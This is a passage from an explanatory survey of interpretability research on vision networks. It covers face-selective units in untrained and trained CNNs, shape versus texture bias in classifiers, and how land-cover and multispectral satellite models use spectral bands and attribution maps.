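| Both upper (a face) | 3.4 |
| Upper left and lower right | 2.2 |
| Both left | 1.0 |
| Both right | 1.0 |
| Upper right and lower left | 0 |
| Both lower (an upside-down face) | 0 |

Although untrained, this unit responds more strongly to a face than to any scrambled version of it, and it doesn't respond to an upside-down face. The face is one of six arrangements, so a random set of weights produces its highest total for the face one time in six. In tests with real photographs, which vary much more, only 0.58% of units in the last convolutional layer and 0.008% in the first are face-selective.

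Baek and colleagues checked whether the units were responding only to parts of faces, such as an eye or a patch of skin. The units responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the units appear to have been selected partly for responding less to scrambled faces. A second control avoided this problem by using distorted pictures that kept the texture of a face but lost its overall arrangement. The units responded less to these as well. They also responded more to four new sets of faces than to non-faces, and more to upright faces than to inverted ones.

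These controls are a good test of whether the units respond to whole faces. But the four-region unit would pass similar controls, so they can't show that training produced the response.

The untrained network also had units that preferred objects other than faces. Among the units that Baek and colleagues examined most closely, 465 preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. They tested the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. A class tended to have more selective units if its pictures produced similar activations. Faces may have selective units just because their layout is simple and fairly constant.

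The team then trained AlexNet on three versions of ImageNet and looked for face-selective units again:

| Network | Face-selective units found | Average index compared with no training |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4,267 | |
| Trained on 500 classes without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
| Trained on ordinary ImageNet | 3,561 | Lower |
| Trained on ImageNet plus a face class | 3,585 | Higher |

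The untrained network had the most face-selective units, but a simple classifier detected faces better from the face-selective units of the network trained with a face class. The number of these units is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has learned about faces. Baek and colleagues suggest that training sharpened the strongly selective units and removed the weak ones. The added class used face pictures from the same study, so some of the sharpening may be specific to those pictures.

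A classifier could also detect faces from the responses of the untrained network's units. It did nearly as well with the 465 face-selective units as with all 43,264. It also succeeded with units selective for the other classes, which makes sense because a picture that activates none of the hand, horn, flower or chair units is probably a face. Only the classifier had been trained, so the units' responses contained information about faces even though the network had no task that used it.

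### Do the untrained units hold up on new pictures?

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) disputes the finding. Dipani and Ratan Murty looked for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 20 untrained networks, using four designs with five sets of random weights each. They required a t-value above 7, meaning that the difference between two averages is more than seven times its standard error. With 288 pictures in a class, this corresponds to an index of about 0.58, compared with the 0.34 needed in the earlier study.

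No untrained network met this standard for all three categories of faces, bodies and scenes. Some may still have had a few selective units, since the paper's methods section says only that "several" had none. When the researchers lowered the threshold to t > 3, an index of about 0.25, they found selective units in the untrained networks, but these units' preferences did not consistently carry over to a separate collection of 320 pictures, whereas those in the 35 trained networks they studied did.

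We can conclude little from the higher threshold, because it only requires a stronger preference. The failure on new pictures is more damaging, because it suggests that a weakly selective unit may be responding to some accidental difference between the original face and non-face pictures. Baek and colleagues did test their units on new pictures, but the new sets they describe contained only faces, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty replaced the other classes as well. The two teams also used different comparison classes and different ways of drawing the random weights, so a direct replication would be useful.

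Whoever is right about untrained networks, a researcher who finds face-selective units in a trained network should run the same search on an untrained copy. This takes little compute, and without it the researcher can't tell how much of the selectivity came from training.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also found that which units count as "face-selective" in a trained network depends on the test pictures. Two sets widely used to find face-selective regions in people's brains picked out very different units in the same network. The units also responded differently from the human face area. That area's responses to 515 photographs were almost identical from person to person, with a correlation of 0.98 after correction for noise, and the best network fell 0.32 short of that. For example, the networks' units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces.

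### Networks trained on objects

Training on objects may produce features that happen to work for faces. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), Zhao, Chen and colleagues took five networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures and retrained only each network's last layer to distinguish faces from objects. All five were more than 97% accurate on new pictures.

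The researchers then measured the activations entering the last layer. Between 10% and 20% of the units tracked whether a picture was correctly classified as a face, between 20% and 30% did so for objects, and some did both. About 5% of units would pass the threshold of p < 0.05 by chance, so there were two to four times as many face units as expected by chance.

The retraining can't have changed these activations, because every layer before the last was frozen and computed the same numbers for a given picture before and after. It could only change how the last layer weighted them. The units that tracked faces must therefore have come from the original training, or from the random weights before it. Zhao and colleagues write that the networks' representations became attuned to faces during the retraining, which can't be true of these activations.

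It is less clear whether that training contained no faces. The researchers say that the faces in ImageNet were blurred, but they cite an announcement from 2021, and Baek and colleagues describe the original collection as containing faces but having no face class. Ready-made networks trained on the original pictures would have been exposed to many faces, for example in pictures of people holding fish or playing trombones. In a second experiment, the researchers pretrained networks on another collection with animals left out and got similar results, so animal faces at least don't seem to be necessary.

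The retrained networks also made some human-like mistakes. They classified 13–20% of pictures of face-like objects as faces, compared with 5–7% of pictures of ordinary objects. The pictures of ordinary objects came from a different collection, which could account for part of this difference. The networks were also 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on upside-down faces than on upright ones. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) also reports human-like responses to face-like objects in networks trained to recognise both faces and objects.

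### Networks trained to recognise people

For a face-recognition network, the interesting question is which differences between people its units represent. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) examines the 512 units in the top layer of a network trained on 5.7 million pictures of 58,020 people and tested on about 22,000 pictures of 3,531 people.

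They first discarded units at random and measured how well the rest matched pictures of the same person. The score is the chance that the remaining units respond more similarly to two pictures of one person than to pictures of two different people, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Units kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 512 | About 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

It didn't matter much which units were kept. The activations of different units were almost uncorrelated, so they don't all seem to carry the same information, unlike the two wheel units that can each cover for the loss of the other. Each unit seems to separate people in its own way, and there are many more units than the task needs.

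Parde and colleagues measured how much a single unit's activation depends on identity by dividing its variation into differences between people and differences between pictures of the same person. For example, a unit might give 4, 5 and 6 for three pictures of Anna and 8, 9 and 10 for three of Ben. The overall mean is 7, and the squared distances from it add up to 28. The squared distances from each person's own mean add up to 2 for Anna and 2 for Ben, or 4 in total. The remaining 24 comes from the difference between Anna and Ben, so identity accounts for 24/28, or 86%, of the variation.

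On average, identity accounted for 69% of the variation in a real unit's activations, and no unit was below 65%. Identity would account for about 16% even if a unit's activations were random, because there are so many people and only about six pictures of each. That makes 69% somewhat less impressive, but it is still very high. Gender accounted for 0.45% on average, and viewpoint (the angle of the head) for 0.20%.

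The network nevertheless holds plenty of information about both. Using all 512 units, a simple classifier identified gender correctly 91.1% of the time, and another method estimated the angle of the head to within about 7 degrees. Units that each carry little information about gender can together identify it accurately. If gender accounts for 0.45% of a unit's variation, the averages for men and women differ by about 0.13 standard deviations, and a guess based on that unit alone would be right about 53% of the time. Combining independent units increases the separation by the square root of their number, so 512 units give 0.13 × √512, or about 3 standard deviations. A guess halfway between the two averages would then be right about 93–94% of the time, close to the measured 91.1%.

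A researcher who examined these units one at a time would find that all of them separate people, but would probably overlook gender and viewpoint and would struggle to name the units. Parde and colleagues found that identity, gender and viewpoint lay largely along different directions in the layer, but every unit's direction overlapped with all three. They argue that a unit here is just one axis of a space, and there is no reason to expect it to stand for a trait that people have a word for.

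Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, do describe some units in a face-recognition network as selective for identities. They manipulated the network and found that these units were important for recognition. The findings are compatible, because a unit can be important for telling people apart without representing anything nameable.

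### Can one unit encode glasses?

A study of another face-recognition network seems to contradict the idea that traits are spread over many units. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, trained classifiers to predict 40 attributes, such as glasses and hair colour, from the network's hidden layers. They then looked for the single most useful unit for each attribute. These are percentages of correct answers:

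| Attribute | Best single unit | Best whole layer | Network trained on the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Glasses | 96.1 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| Hat | 96.3 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Wavy hair | 70.5 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Pointy nose | 65.3 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| Average of all 40 | 77.4 | 83.1 | 90.2 |

The gender result is the most impressive, because few people in the test collection wear hats or glasses, and a classifier that always predicted "no hat" would also score well.

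Diniz and Schwartz's best single unit for gender does far better than any unit Parde and colleagues found. However, Parde's team looked only at the 512 units of the top layer, while Diniz and Schwartz searched every convolutional layer, some of which have hundreds of thousands of units. In the middle layers, the eight best units predicted most attributes about as well as the whole layer did. In the last layers they did much worse, so a trait may have its own unit midway through a network but not at the end. Diniz and Schwartz suggest that units in the last layers become specialised for identity and the attributes spread out among them, which is what Parde's team observed.

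The search also revealed a problem with relying on top-activating images. Some of the units that best predicted glasses did not activate most strongly for people wearing them. A unit that activates strongly for bare faces and weakly for faces with glasses is just as informative as one that does the reverse, but its top-activating images would show people without glasses, so few researchers would think to name it after glasses.

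### Driving and suppressing face-selective units

Only the manipulation by Wang and colleagues, among these measurements, tests whether the network uses its face-selective units. The most direct evidence comes from Topo-Omni, a model that AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) present in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which answers questions about pictures, video and sound. They assigned its units positions on a flat sheet and trained it further so that nearby units would respond alike, as nearby neurons in the brain tend to. Face-selective units formed clusters on the sheet.

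To change what these units contribute, the researchers computed the average activations for faces and for all other pictures, and took the difference:

v = average on faces − average on other pictures

Driving the units means adding a multiple of v to their activations, and suppressing them means subtracting it. Suppose two units average 6 and 5 on faces, and 2 and 4 on everything else, so v, the difference, is (4, 1). If a picture of a chair produces activations of (2, 4), adding v once changes them to (6, 5), the average for faces.

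When the researchers artificially activated 15% of the face-selective units, the model reported a face for nearly every picture, whatever it showed. Activating units selective for bodies, scenes or objects had a similar but much weaker effect. When they suppressed the top 10% of the face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images, the model's accuracy at categorising faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unchanged. Suppressing the units for those other categories had little effect on faces.

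This is strong evidence that the later parts of the model use these units as a sign of a face. Selectivity alone would not have predicted this, because the 339 units in the model's main face region had an average index of only 0.36, close to the minimum needed to pass the test in the untrained AlexNet. Unlike the AlexNet units, which had no trained output to influence, the units in Topo-Omni can determine the model's answer.

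AlKhamissi and colleagues call the face-selective units both sufficient and necessary for perceiving faces. "Sufficient" is fair if it means that artificially activating the units is enough to produce a report of a face. But this doesn't show which visual pattern activates them in an ordinary picture. Activating them could have the same effect if they responded to skin, or to any round object with two dark spots.

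The claim that the units are necessary is harder to defend, because suppression did more than switch them off. Subtracting v from the average non-face, (2, 4), gives (−2, 3), which may be further from a face than any real picture is. Such values might act as strong evidence against a face, causing a wrong answer even if other units would have been enough to recognise it. Setting the units to their average value on non-faces would better test whether they are necessary. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen units would also help, although the small effect of suppressing other categories already makes general damage an unlikely explanation.

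The clusters made the units easier to target as a group, but the causal test doesn't require clusters, since the ski-resort ablations were done in an ordinary network.

### What face cells in macaques encode

Neuroscientists have studied face-selective neurons, or face cells, for decades but still disagree about what these cells encode. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, recorded from the brains of eight macaques looking at pictures of objects that seem to have a face. The face-selective recording sites responded more to these pictures than to pictures of similar objects that don't. This could mean that the sites detect two eyes arranged above a mouth.

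But people's ratings of how face-like a picture looked explained at most about 2% of the variation in the sites' responses. When Sharma and colleagues cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, people found it much harder to see a face, yet the sites still preferred these pictures to the shuffled controls. The preference came mainly from the quarters containing the "eyes", which on their own are just parts of an object. The monkeys may have seen the pictures differently from the people who rated them, but the simplest reading is that these cells respond to eye-like parts and are face-selective because faces have eyes.

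*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that what a face cell responds to can change within a fraction of a second. The researchers described each of about 2,900 pictures of faces and objects with 60 numbers taken from AlexNet's activations, then worked out the direction in this space along which each cell's response increased. If face cells treat faces like any other object, that direction should be the same for faces and objects.

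For about the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a cell's preferred direction in feature space was roughly the same for faces and objects. It pointed towards faces, which would suit a cell that detects them. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the direction for faces changed. In one face-selective region, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their preference along the main dimensions, and the cells began to respond to finer details that distinguish one face from another. The direction for objects showed no similar change. Shi and colleagues conclude that face cells first detect a face and then switch to a code for telling faces apart.

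Averaging over the whole response would mix the two codes and could make the cell appear to have a single, rather odd preference. AlexNet's units can't switch codes like this, because the network processes a picture in one pass and each unit produces a single activation.

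## Do land-cover networks rely on shape, texture or colour?

Faces have the same parts in the same arrangement, which a unit can respond to, but a forest seen from above has no such arrangement. The camera looks straight down, so the image has no natural top, and rotating a field by 90 degrees doesn't change its class. The image often has no central object. Höhl, Obadic and colleagues add in *Opening the Black-Box* (2024) that one satellite image can cover thousands of square kilometres, that many sensors record light people can't see, and that researchers typically design explanation methods for ordinary photographs.

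A network that classifies land-cover images may therefore need different cues. Shape is the outline of an object and the layout of its parts, texture is a fine, repeating surface pattern, and colour is the information lost when an image is converted to greyscale. Researchers test which of these a network depends on by altering the images and checking how its classifications change.

### The claim that networks prefer texture

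In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made pictures whose cues disagree. A program repainted one picture with the surface of another, giving, for example, the outline of a boat filled with the texture of chairs. There were 1,280 such pictures, drawn from 16 classes. The score was

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

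CNNs mostly answered with the texture's class and people with the shape's class. This became a standard account of how networks differ from people.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object to the design of this test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The "texture" also included colour and pieces of outline, so a network that chose "chair" may have recognised part of a chair. The program painted the texture over the background as well as the object, which greatly increased the amount of texture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

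Their main objection is that a network can prefer a cue without needing it. Suppose a network recognises an animal when the evidence for it is above 2, and that shape contributes 3 and texture (skin or fur) contributes 4. The network classifies a cat's outline with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because 4 is more than 3. But if a researcher smooths the fur out of an ordinary picture of a cat, shape still contributes 3, which is enough for the network to classify it as a cat.

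Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) find further faults with the test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that names the shape correctly on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that scores 80% and 20%. The test also lets networks choose only among its 16 classes. When Kim and colleagues allowed every ImageNet label, CNNs named the shape correctly on 4% of the pictures, the texture on 21%, and neither on the remaining three-quarters.

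*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) applies a version of the test to small photographs and reports that standard networks rely mostly on texture.

### What happens when a cue is removed

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy the network kept.

The researchers removed shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline (global shape), and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

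To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. Here is a simplified version that averages each pixel with its immediate neighbours, ignoring any that differ by more than 10:

```
before   10    14    10    14    50    54    50    54
after    12    11.3  12.7  12    52    51.3  52.7  52
```

The ripple shrinks from 4 to about 1, while the jump in the middle, which could be the edge of an object, stays at about 40.

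They tested 800 photographs from 16 everyday classes on networks and on 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from written labels instead of silhouettes. These are the shares of accuracy kept:

| | No global shape | No local shape | No texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
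| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture but depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. They acknowledge, however, that modern training may simply have included pictures more like the shuffled ones, since it often uses pictures with rectangles erased or pasted in.

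The gap between 28% and 80% probably exaggerates the difference between the two cues. By the researchers' measurements, shuffling left 18% of the shape in a picture, while the filter left 52% of the texture. These scales aren't strictly comparable, but the networks seem to have lost much more shape than texture.

The photographs were also easy, chosen mostly because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, removing local shape left an average of 24% of the original accuracy, while removing texture left 62%. Texture therefore mattered more than it did for those photographs, but local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of classes. Corn, zebra and stone wall, which all have distinctive surfaces, were among the exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape.

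Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces. As a control, the researchers drew only those edges on unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the edges alone and 7% with full shuffling, so the edges could account for roughly half of the drop in its score. They caused a much smaller share of the drop in ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, which scored 91% with the edges and 35% with shuffling.

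Even with these allowances, the experiment is strong evidence that CNNs do not recognise photographs mainly by texture. It is still consistent with part of the older finding, because the standard ResNet-50 could also do without most of the overall outline. A network that depends on small pieces of shape might well label a boat filled with pieces of chair as "chair". Kim and colleagues object that the suppression tests do not fully account for fine texture cues, and the distinction between a small shape and a coarse texture depends partly on how the terms are defined.

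### The same tests on images from above

Burgert and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 from random weights on each of five collections of aerial and satellite images: UCMerced, RSD46-WHU, DeepGlobe, PatternNet and AID. The collections have different numbers of classes, so they rescaled each result to allow for guessing:

accuracy kept = (accuracy without the cue − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

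With ten classes, for example, chance accuracy is 10%, so a network that falls from 90% to 50% keeps half (40 / 80) of its accuracy above chance.

Smoothing away texture substantially lowered accuracy on all five collections but had little effect on photographs. Converting the images to greyscale also clearly lowered accuracy. Shuffling lowered it too, but less than it did for photographs.

We would expect this if surface patterns define many of the land-cover classes. Shuffling the pieces of a forest image keeps most of its texture, whereas shuffling a bicycle image breaks up the bicycle's shape. Colour helps because it often differs between classes such as water, bare soil and crops, whereas a car can be any colour.

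The contrast with photographs arises partly because most of the photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet and the land-cover networks were not. When the researchers started the land-cover networks from ImageNet weights, removing texture or colour harmed performance up to 20% less, and removing shape harmed it up to 7% more. The overall pattern remained, but people who adapt a pretrained network, as many do, will probably see a weaker version of it.

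What counts as "texture" also depends on scale. The DeepGlobe images have half-metre pixels, so a car is about nine pixels long and a tree may be smaller. A filter that averages over a dozen pixels can blur an orchard's trees into one another. This could be described as removing the orchard's texture or as removing the shapes of its trees, which most people would call objects if they saw them from the ground. Under either description, the experiment shows that the network needs this fine detail.

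Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods weaken a cue without completely removing it. The main tests also use images unlike any the network was trained on. A network trained on greyscale images might do nearly as well as one trained on colour images, so a large drop in performance shows that this network depends on colour, not that the task requires it.

If converting images to greyscale lowers a network's accuracy on farmland, its output must depend on colour in some way, but the test doesn't identify the internal feature involved. Colour could affect one unit, a direction across hundreds of units, or a feature for green texture that the network never separates into green and texture.

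### Light outside the visible range

The suppression tests used only red, green and blue, while many land-cover networks receive more. A common source is Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission whose images have 13 bands, each recording a different range of wavelengths. *MultiMAE Meets Earth Observation* (2025) lists them:

| Bands | Wavelength (nanometres) | Pixel size |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, green, red | 490, 560, 665 | 10 m |
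| Three "red edge" bands, just beyond red | 705, 740, 783 | 20 m |
| Two near-infrared bands | 842, 865 | 10 m, 20 m |
| Two short-wave infrared bands | 1,610, 2,190 | 20 m |
| Aerosol, water vapour, high cloud | 443, 940, 1,375 | 60 m |

These bands can separate surfaces that look alike. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect a great deal of near infrared, so a common measure of vegetation is

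(near infrared − red) / (near infrared + red)

Suppose a lawn reflects 5% of red light and 45% of near infrared, and a green-painted metal roof reflects 5% and 10%. The two may look the same green, but their normalised difference vegetation index (near infrared minus red, divided by their sum) is (45 − 5) / (45 + 5) = 0.8 for the lawn and (10 − 5) / (10 + 5) = 0.33 for the roof.

Whether a network benefits from bands beyond red, green and blue depends on the task. When *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) restricted networks to those three bands, performance generally fell, most of all in mapping burn scars, some of which may not be visible in ordinary colour. *Emerging Flexible Designs for Geospatial Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) found that dropping the other bands lowered performance only slightly on average on EuroSAT, a collection of Sentinel-2 images in ten land-use classes. On BigEarthNet, a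 larger European collection, dropping the red edge and neighbouring bands lowered performance significantly.

Whether extra bands help also depends on the network. In *geo-eval-harness* (2026), the best network with all bands averaged 78.4 on four collections, and the best with visible light alone averaged 75.8. But of 53 general vision networks adapted to take every band, 49 scored lower than they did with three bands. *Towards True Multispectral Vision-Language Models for Earth Observation* (2026) compared networks by training a simple classifier on their features. Its own network, LEO, rose from 62.0 to 67.4 with the extra bands, while another, DOFA-CLIP, fell from 61.3 to 60.5. A network can make poor use of near infrared, perhaps because it was trained mostly on ordinary colour pictures.

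### Which bands does a network use?

The obvious test is to remove one spectral band and measure how much worse the network performs. *From Bands to Depth* (2026) does this for a network that estimates water depth, and warns that correlated bands can mask each other's effect, as the two redundant wheel units did.

Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, instead built a network that keeps the bands apart until its last step. It classifies a picture by comparing it with prototypes, which are pieces of training pictures that it has learned to treat as typical of a class:

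1. It runs each of the 13 bands separately through the same small CNN, which reduces the band to a two-by-two grid of 64 activations each.
2. It compares each position in the grid with that band's prototypes. There are four prototypes per class and band, or 4 × 10 × 13 = 520 in all.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the closest match anywhere in the grid. If d is the distance between the two lists of activations, the similarity is log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is high when d is near zero and approaches zero as d grows.
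4. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight for each class, adds up the results, and chooses the class with the highest total.

Because the class score is a plain sum, the share that each band contributed to it is exact and needs no attribution method.

On EuroSAT the network was right 92.6% of the time. An ordinary CNN with the same basic design reached 94.5%, and a version whose prototypes combined all the bands reached 93.2%. For a picture of a river, the largest contribution came from a short-wave infrared prototype taken from another river, and it was nearly twice the size of the next largest. Across the correctly classified test pictures, the highest-scoring prototypes tended to come from these bands:

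| Classes | Bands |
|---|---|
| Crops and pasture | Red, red edge, infrared |
| Forest and herbaceous vegetation | Red, infrared |
| Rivers, seas and lakes | Short-wave and other infrared |
| Highways and buildings | Red, aerosol |

Narayanan and Bergen also tested the design on artificial images made of handwritten digits, having chosen in advance which of three input layers determined the right answer. The network gave the irrelevant layer weights near zero, which is good evidence that the method can identify the layers that matter. The method was less reliable at identifying patterns, as the prototype that most often scored highest for the digit 8 was a picture of a 2.

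The prototypes for satellite images are also ambiguous. The grid is only two by two, so each prototype covers a large part of the image, and a match between two rivers in short-wave infrared could reflect the darkness of the water, the line of the bank or the fields on either side. The network shows which band and example matched, but a person still has to guess which feature produced the match.

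Separating the bands also prevents the network from using features that compare bands at the same spot, such as the vegetation measure above, which compares red with near infrared. The network processes each band alone, so its best red match may lie in a different corner from its best infrared match. Its accuracy was still close to the ordinary CNN's, so classifying EuroSAT images seems to require few such comparisons. But an ordinary CNN mixes the bands in its first layer and may well use such comparisons, so these results may not describe how it works.

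### Crediting each band at each place

To study ordinary networks, Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026), in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation*, divide a picture into an eight-by-eight grid and give every band in every square its own score. They leave the rest of the picture alone, replace bands within one square by their average values, and share out the effect with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose the network's score for "forest" depends as follows on which bands of a square keep their true values:

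```
neither    2
red        3
infrared   5
both       8
```

Restoring red first adds 1, and then restoring infrared adds 5. In the opposite order, each adds 3. The averages are therefore 2 for red and 4 for infrared, which add up to the full difference of 6. With 13 bands there are too many orders to try them all, so the method samples ten for each square.

It assigned the most importance for vegetation to the red edge and near infrared, and little to red, when applied to a ResNet-18 trained on EuroSAT. This fits what botanists know about leaves, but that doesn't confirm the attribution, since a network could use something else. The result also differs from that of the prototype network, in which red was among the main bands for crops and forest, though both could be correct. Leaves are dark in red light, and a network might use that darkness as evidence or ignore it because infrared carries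 the same information. Since dropping the invisible bands lowers accuracy only slightly on EuroSAT, either study may show which bands a network happened to use rather than which it needed.

Ma and colleagues checked the scores by removing the highest-ranked pairs of square and band first and tracking how quickly the class score fell. Lower numbers mean that a method found the important pairs sooner. Their method scored 0.140, compared with 0.210 for integrated gradients and 0.213 for a single heatmap multiplied by a single ranking of the bands. They conclude that multiplying the two isn't enough, because a band can be decisive in one part of a picture and irrelevant in another.

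The numbers only partly support this. When they reduced their own scores to one heatmap times one ranking of the bands, the result was 0.168, worse than the 0.140 from the full scores but still well ahead of the other methods. More than half of the advantage over integrated gradients therefore remained without separate scores for each combination of place and band. The test also suits their method, which assigns credit by making the same replacements as the test.

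### Can attribution maps be trusted on these images?

Researchers in this field rarely check their attribution maps quantitatively. Only 16 of the roughly 200 papers that Höhl and colleagues reviewed did so, according to *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025). Klotz and colleagues tested five attribution methods and ten measures of their quality on networks trained on three image collections: BigEarthNet, a version of DeepGlobe, and Five Billion Pixels, which covers parts of China.

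Occlusion and LIME work poorly when a class fills much of the picture. Occlusion covers one part at a time and records how far the prediction falls. In one picture, covering a piece of farmland with a black square *raised* the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99. Plenty of farmland remained in view, and the network did not respond sensibly to a black square. With most of the picture covered, the probability was still 0.38. LIME, which hides many segments at once and fits a simple model to the results, fails for the same reasons. Black is an even worse replacement in near infrared or thermal bands, where readings of zero are very rare.

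Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a fixed total of relevance for each class among the pixels. In a picture of farmland with a small built-up area, the network gave both classes similar confidence, so their totals were similar. The farmland's total was spread over many more pixels, and its highest value was only 0.02, compared with 0.18 for the buildings, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the farmland hardly mattered. Grad-CAM averages its gradients over the whole picture, so it can merge separate objects or miss some. Klotz and colleagues cite a case in which it marked only one of five aeroplanes.

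The measures of quality have problems of their own. Klotz and colleagues disturbed the pictures or the networks slightly, which should leave a measure's verdict alone, and then severely enough to change the prediction, which should alter it. A perfect measure would score 1. They tested two of each kind:

| What the measures check | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Does the map stay much the same when the picture barely changes? | 0.79, 0.68 |
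| Does the map change with the network's weights, or with the class? | 0.68, 0.60 |
| Does the map pick out only a few pixels? | 0.63, 0.57 |
| Does removing the highlighted pixels lower the prediction? | 0.60, 0.56 |
| Do the highlighted pixels lie in the area labelled with the class? | 0.52, 0.51 |

Measures that check whether a map lies inside the labelled area fail because a forest can fill the whole picture, and then every map passes, even a random one. Measures that reward small highlights also fail on such pictures, because they give a low score to a map that correctly marks the whole forest. For one such forest, a map that marked all the trees scored 0.08 and a map that marked one small patch scored 0.47, although the first is the better description.

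Removing pixels was more reliable for one of those two measures on BigEarthNet when the researchers started with the least important areas and filled them with average values. Reliability was then 0.75, compared with 0.61 when they blacked out the most important areas first.

Klotz and colleagues recommend the first two kinds of measure, and Grad-CAM as the general starting point because it had the best average across the measures. The recommendation needs a caveat because, as they say, a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. Their control, a map of random numbers, beat all five real methods on one of the two stability measures in two of the three collections. It also came first in all three on the measure that compares maps for different classes. A random map changes little on average when the picture changes, and, as Binder and colleagues had pointed out, noise scores well on any test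 that rewards difference.

They also summed each map's values across the bands before scoring it. Their advice therefore applies to maps of which parts of an image a network used. Users who want to know whether it used red or near infrared have much less evidence to guide them.

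## Can the features inside land-cover models be named?

Removing colour or infrared from an image can show that a land-cover network depends on it, but not which patterns the network's internal signals respond to. For photographs, researchers find these patterns by looking at the images that activate a signal most strongly or by running a program that names the pattern. Both methods are harder to apply to land cover, and there is less research on it. Höhl and colleagues found about 70 times as many papers on machine learning in remote sensing as on explaining that machine learning. In *Explainable AI for Earth Observation*, Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk (2023) list attribution maps among the most common techniques, but these maps don't identify features.

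### Why a ten-metre pixel is hard to name

The pixels that activate a feature most are harder to interpret than a photograph of a wheel, because each is just a coloured square, ten metres on each side, that could be part of a maize field, a lawn or a reed bed. Researchers can show the surrounding land too, but people may then name the feature after the surroundings instead of the pixel. Some models also take in a year of measurements, including infrared and radar. A feature in such a model might respond to fields that turn from green to bare in August, a change that no single picture shows.

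Neighbouring pixels also tend to be alike. A hundred of these pixels cover one hectare, so a feature's top 100 pixels could all come from one field. Researchers can avoid this by choosing pixels that lie far apart, but climate, soil and farming change gradually, so even distant pixels may share them. A feature that is active only in the Amazon basin could be named "rainforest", "wet climate" or "northern South America" about equally well.

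Programs that name units in networks trained on photographs don't transfer easily to land-cover models. LINE tests a name by generating pictures of it. *Text2Earth* (2025) presents a generator of satellite images, but a generated picture can't replace a year of optical and radar measurements. Other programs rely on CLIP, which its developers called "quite weak" on satellite images. Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026) point this out in *APERTURE* and add that similar models trained on satellite images can recognise whole classes but not the concepts that make them up.

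Researchers can instead compare features with maps of what is on the ground. For *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) collected 14 such maps, which partly contradict each other. Land with scattered trees over grass shows how this happens:

| Map | Pixel size | Classes | Label for scattered trees over grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA WorldCover | 10 m | 11 | No class of its own, so trees, shrubland or grassland |
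| Local Climate Zones | 100 m | 17 | Scattered trees |
| ESA CCI Land Cover | 300 m | 37 | One of several mosaics of trees, shrubs and herbs |
| MODIS land cover | 500 m | 17 | Savanna or woody savanna |

The maps also cover different years, and one 500-metre MODIS pixel has a single label for an area that spans 2,500 ten-metre pixels. A signal could track scattered trees perfectly and still match only some of the maps.

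### AlphaEarth and Tessera

Benson and colleagues studied Earth embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a place. Stewart, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Earth Embeddings* that people can analyse these numbers directly, without processing the original images or running a large model. For example, someone mapping forests can train a simple classifier on the embeddings of a few labelled pixels and apply it elsewhere. Each number, also called a raw dimension, is then equivalent to a unit.

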